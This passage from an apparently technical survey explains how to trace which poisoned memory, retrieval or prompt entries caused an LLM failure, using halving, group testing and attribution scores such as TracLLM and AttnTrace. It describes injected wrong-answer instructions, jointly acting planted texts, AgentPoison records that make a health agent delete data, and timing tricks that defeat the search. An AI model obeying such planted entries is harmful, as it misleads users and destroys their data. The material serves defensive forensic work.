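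In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used *ddmin* to shorten the worked examples in a prompt while keeping the output the same. They removed an average of 65% of the characters across six models. They accepted a cut only if a repeat run also gave the right output, and treated inconsistent results as unresolved. But when they ran each shortened prompt ten more times at temperature zero, only four of the six models gave the right output every time. Two matching runs evidently don't establish that a reduced group of entries reproduces a failure.

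These projects searched within a single prompt rather than a large store, and most of the units they searched through were words or characters. They show that yes-or-no verdicts on model output can guide the search. *TracLLM* also narrows down long prompts by splitting them, but it uses scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

### How errors accumulate

After one wrong result, plain halving keeps searching the wrong half until the end. If each step is right 95% of the time, all ten steps are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Repeating each test and accepting the majority result improves the odds considerably.

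| Runs per test | All 10 tests right | Total runs | All 33 tests right | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 | 18% | 33 |
| 3 | 93% | 30 | 79% | 99 |
| 5 | 99% | 50 | 96% | 165 |

Teo and Scarlett (2021), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*, give a general rule. Let ρ be the probability that one run gives the wrong result, and δ the acceptable probability of error after the vote. It is then enough to run each test

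ln(1/δ) / D times, where D = ½ ln(1 / (4ρ(1 − ρ))).

For δ = 0.001, this gives 9 runs when ρ is 5% and 80 when ρ is 30%. The rule is conservative, since five runs almost reach that accuracy when ρ is 5%.

A majority vote is a poor choice when the errors all go one way. If the model never gives the bad output without poison, and a poisoned entry triggers it on 70% of runs, a majority vote over five runs has a 16% chance of missing the entry. Counting the test as positive if any run gives the bad output reduces that chance to 0.24%, and also lets a positive test stop at the first bad output.

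All these figures assume that errors in different runs are independent, but at temperature zero they are not. Sampling at a nonzero temperature does not help if the group of entries being tested causes the error, for example because a harmless entry in the group contradicts the poisoned one.

Backtracking takes fewer tests than repeating each one many times. The investigator treats the store as a tree, with all the entries at the root and each group branching into its two halves. Before splitting a group, they test it again. If it no longer reproduces the failure, an earlier result was probably wrong, and they go back up to the larger group. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes this method. If each test has a fixed error rate below one half, Teo and Scarlett report that one version, by Feige, needs a number of tests proportional to log n, plus a term proportional to log(1/δ), where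 δ is now the acceptable error for the whole search.

Another approach gives every entry a probability of being the culprit and updates it after each test. The algorithm in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) starts with equal probabilities and tests a group that holds about half of the total probability each time. With a 5% error rate, a positive result multiplies the probabilities inside the group by 1.9 and those outside by 0.1. A wrong result makes the real culprit look unlikely without ruling it out, so later tests can correct the mistake. For n entries and an error rate of ρ, the best methods of this kind need about log₂ n / (1 − h(ρ)) tests plus smaller terms, where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). For 1,024 entries and a 5% error rate, the main term is 14, compared with 50 runs when each test is decided by a majority of five.

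### When halving fails

Halving works reliably only if the failure recurs whenever the poisoned entry is present. In the experiment on email agents, a malicious rule stored only in memory worked in 33.3% of sessions. If an investigator ran each test once, a half containing such a rule would look harmless two times out of three. For a rule at a random place among 1,024 entries, each of the ten steps would pick the correct half about two-thirds of the time, and the whole search would find the rule less than 2% of the time.

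Plain halving is also reliable only if adding entries never hides the failure, a property Zeller calls monotony. Suppose entry 3 contains the false claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, entry 2 correctly denies it, and entry 7 makes the model ignore entry 2. The whole store produces the wrong answer. Entries 1–4 do not, because they include the denial but not entry 7, so plain halving moves on to the other half, which doesn't contain entry 3. *ddmin* recovers in this case because its finer split tests entries 3–4 without the denial. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses *ddmin* to shorten the descriptions an agent uses to choose its skills, explicitly requires monotony.

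A retriever can break this condition too. If it returns five texts, a poisoned text ranked ninth has no effect on the original answer. When the search tests half of the store, some of the higher-ranked texts may be missing, so the poisoned text can move into the top five and cause the failure. The search may then find a poisoned entry that did not cause the recorded event.

When a group of entries is unexpectedly harmless, the investigator can reverse the verdict and search for the entry that hides the failure. Zeller did this with a C compiler that crashed on a certain program, but not when all 31 of its listed optimisation options were switched on. With "no crash" as the result to preserve, *ddmin* took seven tests to find one option that prevented the crash, and seven more to find a second.

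Each group must also fit in the prompt without diluting the effect of the poison. If the software pastes the whole group into the prompt, the first test on 1,024 notes of 100 words each contains more than 50,000 words. That may be more text than the model can accept, or the model may overlook the one note that matters. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the second problem with a failing test file of over 3 megabytes. The model repairing the program ignored the relevant part until *ddmin* had cut the file to three lines. If the same thing happened in a search for poison, the half that contains the cause would look harmless however often the investigator repeated the test.

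Starting with small groups avoids this problem. With groups of at most 20 notes, however, finding one poisoned entry among 1,024 takes up to 57 tests instead of ten. A retrieval database rarely has this problem, because the retriever puts only a few texts in the prompt no matter how large the half is.

Pieces can also be too small, because an instruction hidden in a document may run across several passages, none of which has any effect alone. *PromptLocate* (2025), a method for finding injected instructions within a document, therefore checks each passage together with the ones before it, which supply context. It uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch of the document that a trained detector flags. It then marks the last passage of that stretch, leaves it out, and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing.

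### Choosing where to split

The way the store is halved doesn't change the number of tests needed to find a single poisoned entry, but it matters when there are several. About half the time, the first random split separates a pair of entries that only work together. For a group of three, this happens about three-quarters of the time. Each separation forces *ddmin* to make finer splits and run more tests.

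Splitting by date keeps entries that arrived together in the same group. If the two entries in a joint pair arrived one after the other, the first split separates them only when the boundary falls between them. For a pair at a random position in a store of 1,024 entries, the chance of that is 1 in 1,023. Zeller similarly recommends grouping changes by date or source, because changes that depend on one another are easier to test together. Date order also helps with redundant poison. After finding one poisoned entry, the investigator can remove everything that arrived in the same hour and replay. If there were three poisoned entries and the failure stops, this one test replaces the 22 otherwise needed to find the other two.

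Splitting by source can identify the source of a poisoned entry before the search is over. Suppose the 1,024 entries come from 16 sources with 64 entries each. Four tests identify the source and six more identify the entry, so the total is still ten, but the operator can suspend the source after the fourth test. If all three redundant entries came from that source, a fifth test with the source removed shows that the failure stops.

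Both orders rely on records that many memory systems do not keep, and an attacker can exploit either order. Someone who plants one entry of a joint pair in January and the other in December, from different accounts, ensures that the first split by date will separate them, but cannot ensure this with a random split. Starting with source or date makes sense where the records are reliable, as does shuffling the entries and starting again if neither half reproduces the failure.

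However the investigator splits the store, each test depends on the result of the one before, so the tests cannot all run at once. This hardly matters when a replay takes a second. But with a training set, each test may require a new training run, so 33 tests in sequence could take weeks. Testing pools fixed in advance or clustering the data recursively may suit that problem better.

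## Testing entries in overlapping pools

A *pool* is a group of entries tested together in one run. When replays are slow but many can run at once, an investigator saves time by choosing the pools before seeing any results. Dorfman's 1943 blood-testing scheme saves some of this time because it needs only two rounds of tests.

### Dorfman's two rounds

In the first round, the investigator divides the store into pools of m entries and runs an inclusion test on each pool. A pool is positive if the failure appears and negative otherwise. Every entry in a negative pool is clean, so in the second round the investigator tests only the entries from positive pools, each on its own. This works if every poisoned entry can cause the failure by itself and no test gives a wrong result. All figures before the section on wrong results rely on these two assumptions.

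Let c be the contamination ratio, and suppose each entry is poisoned independently with probability c. Each entry carries a 1/m share of one pooled test, and it needs a second test if its pool is positive, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − c)ᵐ. The average number of tests per entry is therefore

1/m + 1 − (1 − c)ᵐ.

At 1% contamination, the best pool size is 11. The formula then gives 0.091 + 0.105 = 0.196 tests per entry, or about 196 tests for a store of 1,000 entries.

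| Contamination ratio | Best pool size | Average tests per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 63 |
| 1% | 11 | 196 |
| 5% | 5 | 426 |
| 10% | 4 | 594 |
| 20% | 3 | 821 |
| 30% | 3 | 990 |

Dorfman's scheme stops paying at 30.7%. More flexible schemes pay for slightly longer. Suppose the investigator tests two entries together and, if the pair is positive, tests the first of them alone. If the first is clean, the second must be poisoned. If the first is poisoned, the second goes back into the store untested. On average this takes 1 + 2c − c² tests and settles 2 − c entries, so it beats single tests as long as c is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that above this ratio no procedure needs fewer tests on average than testing every entry alone. (The 36.9% limit in the discussion of halving is for the number of tests in the worst case.)

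Overlapping pools need fewer tests than separate ones when poison is rare. For example, an investigator can arrange 625 entries in a 25-by-25 grid and test each row and column as a pool, which takes 50 tests. Only entries whose row and column both test positive need individual tests. At 1% contamination there are about 35 of these, so the total is about 85 tests, compared with about 122 for Dorfman's separate pools.

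### Decoding six pools by hand

If the pools overlap enough, one round of testing can suffice. For example, in the store of eight entries where entries 3 and 6 are redundant poison, each entry can go in a different pair of pools.

| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Positive |
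| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Negative |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |

The simplest decoder is COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit), which clears every entry that appears in a negative pool and flags the rest as suspect. Pool E clears 1, 2 and 4, and pool F clears 5 and 7, so COMP flags 3, 6 and 8.

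DD, short for "definite defectives", starts from the same three suspects and looks for positive pools that contain only one of them. Entry 3 is the only suspect in pool B, and entry 6 is the only suspect in pool D, so both must be poisoned. DD reports these two and assumes that entry 8 is clean.

With perfect tests, COMP flags every poisoned entry but may also flag clean ones, while DD flags only poisoned entries but may miss some. If entry 8 were also poisoned, all six results would be the same, because both of its pools are already positive. DD clears it only because the method assumes that poison is rare. The investigator can find out whether entry 8 is poisoned by testing it alone.

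### The cost for 1,000 entries

For larger stores, the investigator can fill the pools at random, putting each entry in each pool with probability p. A pool clears a given clean entry if it contains that entry and none of the k poisoned ones. This happens with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). With five poisoned entries, the best p is 1/6, and each pool then has a 6.7% chance of clearing any given clean entry.

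In a very large store, COMP almost always succeeds with slightly more than e·k·ln n pools and almost always fails with slightly fewer. For n = 1,000 and k = 5 the formula gives 94, but at this size 94 pools are not enough for a reliable answer. Each clean entry has a 0.15% chance of appearing in no negative pool, so on average COMP wrongly flags about 1.5 of the 995 clean entries, and its list is exactly right only about 37% of the time. The chance of wrongly flagging any entry falls below 5% with 143 pools and below 1% with 166. With the same 94 pools, DD finds exactly the right five entries about 95% of the time, according to an approximate calculation.

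Some designs always identify the poisoned entries correctly if there are no more than five. For any five entries that might be poisoned, such a design must place every other entry in at least one pool that contains none of the five. Aldridge and colleagues give a formula by which just under 600 pools are enough here. In general, the number of pools these designs need grows roughly with k² rather than k. The guarantee would matter if an attacker knew the pools and could choose which entries to poison accordingly. An investigator can prevent this by drawing the pools at random after freezing the store, and can then use designs that need fewer pools.

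A second round of testing is usually a better way to remove the remaining error. After 60 random pools, about 20 entries are still uncleared on average, five of them poisoned. Testing these one at a time brings the total to about 80 tests.

| Method, for five poisoned entries in 1,000 | Tests | Rounds | Chance of error if tests are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bound | 43 | Any number | Not a method |
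| Repeated halving | 55 | 55 | None |
| 60 random pools, then single tests | About 80 on average | 2 | None |
| Dorfman's scheme with pools of 14 | At most 142 | 2 | None |
| Random pools with DD | 94 | 1 | About 5% |
| Random pools with COMP | 94 | 1 | About 63% |
| Random pools with COMP | 143 | 1 | Under 5% |
| Pools that never err | Under 600 | 1 | None |

One-round designs lose their advantage sooner than Dorfman's scheme as contamination rises. In a store of 1,000 entries, COMP's formula gives more than 1,000 pools once about 53 entries (roughly 5%) are poisoned.

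All these figures come from theorems and calculations about abstract tests, not from experiments on AI systems. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade, 2023) reports the closest experiment. Ghosh and colleagues trained a neural network to count the objectionable images in a pool of, for example, eight. The counts contained errors, but decoding them still identified the objectionable images accurately, with much less computation than checking each image separately. This is some evidence that the decoders tolerate a neural network's mistakes. However, an investigator has to use a language model that, unlike this network, was not trained to read pools.

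### Wrong results

If the model gives the bad answer on 5% of runs without any poison, some clean pools will be false positives. A negative pool still proves that its entries are clean, so COMP still misses no poisoned entries, and the number of pools its formula requires rises only from 94 to 99.

False negatives do far more damage, because COMP clears an entry if even one of its pools tests negative. With 94 pools, each poisoned entry appears in about 16. If 5% of the pools that should be positive come back negative, COMP will clear any given poisoned entry more than half the time.

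Noisy COMP, a variant described by Aldridge and colleagues, counts an entry's results instead of relying on any single one. Suppose tests err 5% of the time in both directions, and the investigator sizes the pools so that about half test positive. A poisoned entry's pools will then test positive about 95% of the time, and a clean entry's about 50%. If the investigator places each entry in 37 pools and flags it when at most six of them test negative, a rough calculation gives a total of about 270 pools to keep the chance of any mistake below 5%. The same design with perfect tests would need about 110. No decoder could be reliable with fewer than about 60 pools at this error rate.

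More elaborate decoders come closer to that limit. Belief propagation gives every entry a starting probability of being poisoned, then repeatedly updates it using the pool results and the current probabilities of the other entries in each pool. In simulations by Aldridge and colleagues with 500 items, ten of them defective, and a 5% error rate, belief propagation needed the fewest pools of the five decoders compared, and noisy COMP needed the most. They note that the decoders that performed best in these simulations also have the least theory behind them.

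### Dilution in large pools

In group testing's "dilution" model, each poisoned entry independently fails to act with probability d, so a pool with j poisoned entries tests positive with probability 1 − dʲ. If d is 30%, a pool tests positive 70% of the time with one poisoned entry and 91% of the time with two. A version of belief propagation can decode results under this model. Repeated runs also help, as they do in halving. With three runs per pool, the chance of missing a lone poisoned entry falls from 30% to 2.7%.

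That model does not account for the clean entries, which can hide the poison in a long prompt, as they can in halving. With p = 1/6, an average pool from a store of 1,000 entries has about 167 entries, or nearly 17,000 words if each is a 100-word note.

Limiting the pool size adds relatively few tests. If the investigator puts each entry in two pools of 20 and then tests the uncleared entries individually, finding five poisoned entries among 1,000 takes about 113 tests on average, compared with about 80 when pool size is unlimited. The investigator should check beforehand that one known bad entry still causes the failure when mixed with 19 clean ones.

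### Entries that act only sometimes

A poisoned entry may also be active only in some sessions. *Probabilistic Group Testing in Distributed Computing with Attacked Workers* (Jain, Cardone and Mohajer, 2023) studies this pattern in networks where some computers return wrong answers only part of the time. In its model, each bad computer misbehaves in a given time slot with probability a and behaves the same way in every test during that slot, so repeating a test within the slot adds no information. Something similar could happen if a planted memory works only with certain wordings of a request and the investigator replays all the pools with one wording before trying another.

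Their decoder gives each item a score in every slot. The score is 1 if all the pools containing the item were positive, 0 if any was negative, and a small fixed amount if the item was in no pool. After the last slot, the decoder flags the items with high total scores. Jain and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is at most proportional to k ln n / a, so finding an entry that acts a third of the time takes about three times as many tests as finding one that always acts. The constant in their theorem is too large to be useful here, since the bound is more than 46,000 tests for five entries in 1,000 that act a third of the time.

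A simpler method does better if the model never fails without poison. The investigator runs the same 143 pools in 12 different slots and counts a pool as positive if it was positive in any slot. Each poisoned entry has a 99.2% chance of acting in at least one slot. When it acts, all the pools that contain it turn positive together. COMP can then decode the combined results as usual, with a total chance of error under 9%. This takes 1,716 runs, compared with 12,000 for testing 1,000 entries one at a time in each of 12 slots.

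### Entries that work only together

In the six-pool example, suppose entries 3 and 6 are joint poison. No pool contains both, so all six pools test negative, and COMP clears the whole store.

Removal tests solve this problem without requiring more tests. If the failure needs every one of the poisoned entries, removing a pool stops the failure exactly when the pool contains at least one of them. The investigator can therefore remove each of the same six pools in turn and record "positive" when the failure stops. The results match the table above, and DD again identifies 3 and 6 as poisoned. The numbers of tests for 1,000 entries also stay the same, as long as the removal tests are as reliable as the inclusion tests. An investigator who doesn't know whether the poison is redundant or joint can run both sets, which doubles the number of tests.

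Neither set fits if the failure needs some minimum number of poisoned entries, such as any two of five. Researchers call this case threshold group testing. In one version that Aldridge and colleagues describe, a pool is positive when the poisoned share of its entries is above an upper limit, negative when it is below a lower limit, and equally likely to be positive or negative in between. Clearing every entry in a negative pool no longer works, because a pool with one poisoned entry can test negative.

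Counting still works, because a poisoned entry's pools are positive more often than a clean entry's. If any two of five poisoned entries are enough to make a pool positive, and each entry goes into 30% of the pools, then the pools containing a given poisoned entry are positive 76% of the time, compared with 47% for a clean entry. Telling poisoned entries from clean ones among 1,000 entries takes roughly 400 pools, several times as many as for ordinary poison.

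### An unknown number of poisoned entries

The best value of p depends on k, which the investigator seldom knows. COMP tolerates a wrong guess of k fairly well. It needs about 36% more pools than with a correct guess if k is twice the guess, and about 21% more if k is half the guess, so guessing high is safer.

The investigator can also estimate k, the number of poisoned entries. If each entry goes into a pool with probability 1 − 2^(−1/g), half of the pools will be positive when there are g poisoned entries. The investigator can therefore try g = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and get a rough value for k from where the positive share drops below half. With five poisoned entries, about 58% of pools are positive at g = 4 and 35% at g = 8. Distinguishing these shares takes dozens of tests, which in a store of 1,000 entries could be as many as the search needs, so the estimate makes more sense in a much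 larger store.

### Graded results and sparse regression

Many systems can report how probable the bad answer was, which may show how much poison a pool contains. A yes-or-no verdict discards this information. Suppose that in the six-pool example, entry 3 raises a pool's score by 2 and entry 6 raises it by 1. Pools A to D then score 2, 2, 1 and 1. If entry 8 were also poisoned and added 1, they would score 3, 2, 2 and 1, but the yes-or-no results would be the same in both cases.

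Sparse regression turns such scores into a list of suspects. It assumes that a pool's score, measured from a clean baseline, is the sum of its entries' effects plus some noise. Let y be the list of T scores, X the table of zeros and ones showing which entries are in which pools, and b the unknown effects. The usual method, LASSO, chooses the b that minimises

(1/2T) ‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ|bⱼ|.

The squared term penalises effects that fit the scores badly. The other term penalises every nonzero effect, so the solution sets most effects to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer suspect entries. LASSO can work with far fewer pools than entries. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a number of pools proportional to k ln(n/k) is enough if few entries matter and no two small sets of effects would produce the same scores. In their image experiments, counts outperformed yes-or-no results when objectionable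 images were relatively common.

The penalty also shrinks the effects it keeps, which makes it hard to judge whether a small one is real. In *Robust Non-adaptive Group Testing under Errors in Group Membership Specifications*, Banerjee, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) correct for this shrinkage and then run a statistical test on each effect. They also give every pool an unknown error term, which they penalise too, because laboratory technicians may put the wrong samples in a pool. A pool with a large error term was probably mixed wrongly. These error terms could also help an investigator whose software silently cut entries from an overlong prompt, although Banerjee and colleagues did not test them on language models.

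LASSO's main weakness here is that it assumes the entries' effects add up. Two redundant entries may each raise the probability of the bad answer from 0 to 95%, but together they cannot raise it to 190%. Entries that work only jointly have no effect until they appear together. ContextCite, a method for scoring the parts of a prompt, applies LASSO to a transformed probability of the language model's output rather than to the probability itself.

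### Choosing between splitting and pools

If a replay takes a second, repeated halving is the natural choice. It needs the fewest runs of the methods in the table, and 55 runs in sequence take less than a minute.

The choice changes when runs are slow and several can go at once, as when retraining a model on pooled training data. Suppose a run takes six hours and costs $100, and the investigator can do 30 at a time. Halving would cost $5,500 and take almost two weeks. Sixty random pools followed by single tests would cost about $8,000 and usually finish in 18 hours. A single round with DD is worth considering only if a second round would take too long.

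Noise strengthens the case for pools over halving. When false positives and false negatives each occur at a 5% rate, halving with a majority vote over five runs takes 275 runs to find five poisoned entries and is right about 94% of the time. Noisy COMP needs about 270 runs for similar reliability, but they can all happen at the same time. The sequential methods that update a probability for every entry should need fewer runs than either, so they remain the best option when money matters more than time.

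Testing entries one at a time is simpler when the contamination ratio is above about 30%. If the poison depends on a mixture of required and interchangeable entries, such as entry 3 together with either 6 or 7, neither inclusion nor removal pools fit the pattern. *ddmin* is safer in that case because it makes no assumption about how the entries combine.

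## Ranking entries by their contribution to an output

Halving and pooled testing reduce each replay to a yes-or-no result, but a language model can also compute how probable the bad output was. A *contribution score* uses that probability to estimate how much an entry, or a group of entries, made that output more likely. The investigator scores every entry in the recorded prompt, ranks them and examines those at the top.

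### Why a probability is more useful than a verdict

To find the probability of a recorded answer, the investigator appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The model generates no new text, so the result contains no sampling noise.

Removing an entry might lower the probability of the answer "Tim Cook" from 95% to 90%. At temperature zero the model would still answer "Tim Cook", so a removal test that compares only answers would miss the change. With ordinary sampling, an investigator would need more than 400 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Computing the probabilities directly takes two runs, one with the entry and one without it.

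The probability applies to one exact wording, which makes a long answer hard to score as a whole. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the investigator pick one statement and compute its probability given the part of the answer before it. When a hosted model does not provide these probabilities, Wang and colleagues replay the prompt and compare the new answer with the recorded one using BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share.

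### Four scores on one example

Let S be the set of n entries in the prompt, and let v(G) be the probability of the bad output when the prompt contains only the entries in G. In the eight-entry store, suppose the bad output has a probability of 2% without poison, and consider three cases:

- Isolated: only entry 3 is poisoned, and it raises the probability to 90%.
- Redundant: either entry 3 or entry 6 raises it to 90%, and both together raise it to 95%.
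- Joint: either entry alone raises it to 5%, and both together raise it to 90%.

*Single-text scoring* puts one entry in the prompt at a time and scores entry i as v({i}). *Leave-one-out* removes one entry at a time and measures the drop, v(S) − v(S \ {i}). These are graded versions of inclusion and removal tests on single entries.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. It averages what entry i adds to every possible group of the other entries:

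φ(i) = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) ], summed over all groups G that do not contain i.

Another way to compute entry i's Shapley value is to add the entries to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the probability rises when entry i is added. In the redundant case, entry 3 adds 0.88 if it comes before entry 6 and 0.05 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.465.

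Eight entries can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so the investigator samples e orders and averages the rises. Each order takes n runs, for a total of e × n runs.

ContextCite instead draws random groups, including each entry with probability one half, and fits the equation

ln( v(G) / (1 − v(G)) ) ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the entries in G.

The weight wᵢ is the score of entry i. The left side, called the logit, suits a sum of effects better than a probability would, because the logit can take any value and a probability cannot exceed 1. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO. In one example, 32 random groups were enough to score 98 sentences about Antarctica.

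The table gives the exact scores of entry 3 in each case, using all possible groups and no LASSO penalty.

| Score | Isolated | Redundant | Joint | Any clean entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.88 | 0.465 | 0.44 | 0 |
| ContextCite weight | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0 |

Single-text scoring and leave-one-out have the same weaknesses as the yes-or-no tests they are based on. Each gives entry 3 a score of only 0.05 in one of the three cases, and in a real prompt, a harmless text on the same subject could easily score higher. The Shapley value and the ContextCite weight are well above zero in all three cases but take more runs to estimate.

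These scores measure how much an entry caused an answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish from whether it supports the answer. A planted command to ignore everything else and print a certain date causes the answer without supporting it, so a search for supporting evidence could miss it. But the entries that cause an answer often support it too. When Wang and colleagues scored ordinary answers from the Wikipedia database, a language model judged that the top-ranked text supported the answer in 77% of cases.

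### How TracLLM narrows the search

Sampling Shapley values for every text in a long prompt is slow. TracLLM avoids much of this work by scoring groups of texts and discarding the low-scoring groups. The investigator chooses K, the number of texts to report.

1. Split the texts in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Compute a contribution score for each group, treating it as a single text.
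3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and remove the others from the prompt.
4. If any remaining group has more than one text, split each such group in half and return to step 2. Otherwise, report the K texts.

With 200 texts and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps five groups, splits them into ten groups of 12 or 13, and continues until each group is a single text. This takes at most six rounds and 58 group scores.

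Each round has at most 2K groups, and scoring them with e random orders takes one run per group per order, so a round takes at most 2Ke runs. The groups halve in size each round, so there are at most about log₂ n rounds. The total is therefore O(K e log n) runs, compared with O(e n) for plain Shapley sampling. For 200 texts and 20 orders, this is at most 1,160 runs instead of 4,000.

The prompts also get shorter as the search discards texts. If each of the 200 texts has 100 words, the model processes about 2 million words for one order of plain Shapley sampling, compared with about 220,000 words per order across all of TracLLM's rounds.

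Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of a group's rises, because a redundant or joint text adds little in many of the orders. In the redundancy example, this would give entry 3 a score of about 0.88 instead of 0.465. With five planted texts per question in the Wikipedia database, the change raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90. They also run the search separately with single-text, leave-one-out and Shapley scores, and give each text the highest of its three results.

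### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM reports every responsible text when those texts are either all redundant or all needed together, and K is at least their number. The proof also assumes exact Shapley values, with v equal to 1 if the model gives the output and 0 otherwise.

Under these conditions, a group with no responsible text never changes the result, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with at least one responsible text changes the result in some orders, so its value is positive. At most K groups can have positive values, and all of them survive each round.

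The theorem does not cover mixed cases, such as a failure that needs either A and B together or C alone. If the three texts are in different groups, their Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the search keeps all three groups when K = 3. But if A and C are in the same group, that group causes the failure on its own, and B's group adds nothing because C is present whenever A is. B's group then scores zero, like a clean group, and the search may discard it.

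For example, let A, B and C be entries 3, 6 and 4 in the eight-entry store. With K = 3, the search starts with four pairs. The pair 3–4 scores 1 and the other three pairs score zero. The search keeps two of those three, so if ties break at random, it drops entry 6 one time in three. In a large store with the three texts at random positions, the search drops A or B about 25% of the time with K = 3, and about 15% with K = 5.

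Searching again can correct this. If the investigator deletes only entry 4, the failure persists because entries 3 and 6 are still in the store. They now meet the theorem's conditions, and a second search finds both. But the first search always reports K texts, and one of them may be entry 3. An investigator who deletes everything on the list would then stop the failure but leave entry 6 in the store.

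### Experiments with planted texts

In their main test, Wang and colleagues used 100 documents, averaging about 11,000 words each, from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. They then cut the documents into 100-word passages and had each method report five of them. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

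| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 groups | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Single-text scoring | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Recall stays below 0.8 even for the best methods because some instructions ran across two passages. The average document therefore had about six poisoned passages, and a method that reports only five cannot find them all.

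Because each instruction worked on its own, single-text scoring matched TracLLM, and it took about a hundredth of the time. Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy left four others in place. Leave-one-out and single-text scoring both take one run per passage, but leave-one-out was much slower because each of its runs processes almost the whole document.

The number of copies probably explains the other results too. One of five redundant texts produces a large rise only if it comes before the other four, which happens in a fifth of random orders. The chance that a given text never comes first is 33% with five orders and 1.2% with 20. ContextCite has a similar difficulty because a random half of the prompt leaves out all five copies only once in 32 draws, so only about 16 of 500 groups contain no poison. By contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked a single injected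 instruction first more than 95% of the time.

TracLLM did better than single-text scoring when there was less poison. With one injected instruction, its average recall over three sets of documents was 0.93, against 0.84 for single-text scoring. With one false text per question in a retrieval database, its recall was 0.92, against 0.78. TracLLM's precision in these two tests was only 0.24 and 0.18, because a method that reports five texts cannot exceed 0.2 when only one is poisoned. The first figure is above 0.2 because an injected instruction can run across two passages. Since most of the reported texts are not poisoned, an investigator should test them before deleting any.

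The two methods differ much more when poisoned texts work together. Wang and colleagues planted one text stating that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea." and another telling the model to answer the question with Bob's favourite phrase. The attack worked on GPT-4o-mini 65% of the time. Single-text scoring had a recall of 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. In the entertainment-magazine attack, TracLLM found 91% of the planted texts, compared with 36% for single-text scoring. Both methods had to use BLEU instead of probabilities, so TracLLM does not need access to the model's internals.

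TracLLM also found poisoned records in an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues gave a health records agent 50 past cases from its memory, three of which were AgentPoison records designed to make it delete data whenever a trigger appeared. TracLLM reported five cases, including all three poisoned ones, for a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.6, the highest possible with five reports. Removing the reported cases reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to zero. The test was favourable because every planted record contained the trigger and gave it as the reason for the deletion.

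If an attacker plants more than K texts, the investigator can remove the reported texts, replay the event and run TracLLM again until the output changes. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten instructions per MuSiQue document. The procedure stopped after an average of 2.11 runs, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80, and the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%. This stopping rule suits redundant poison, but with joint poison the output can change after only one planted text is removed, leaving the others in place.

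### Using attention weights

A faster approach uses the model's attention weights. When a language model processes a token, components called attention heads assign each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights that these heads assign to each text in the prompt when they process the tokens of the bad output.

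Simply averaging these weights over a text works less well because most of the weight falls on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest is largely noise. Each head's weights also add up to 1, so several texts that support the same answer each receive only part of the weight.

AttnTrace deals with the noise by averaging only the five most heavily weighted tokens in each text. To reduce the division of attention, it builds 30 smaller prompts, each containing a random 40% of the texts. If five redundant texts are present, an average prompt contains only two. The final score is

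A(t) = (1/30) × the sum of a_b(t) over the 30 prompts.

Here a_b(t) is the average weight of the top five tokens of text t in prompt b, or zero if t is not in that prompt. The method takes 30 runs no matter how many texts there are.

| Test | TracLLM: precision, recall | Seconds | AttnTrace: precision, recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five instructions, MuSiQue | 0.94, 0.77 | 404 | 0.99, 0.81 | 22 |
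| Five false texts, HotpotQA database | 0.80, 0.80 | 135 | 0.95, 0.95 | 8 |
| Two joint instructions | 0.43, 0.98 | 389 | 0.42, 0.98 | 21 |
| Two joint false texts | 0.37, 0.91 | 150 | 0.40, 0.99 | 9 |

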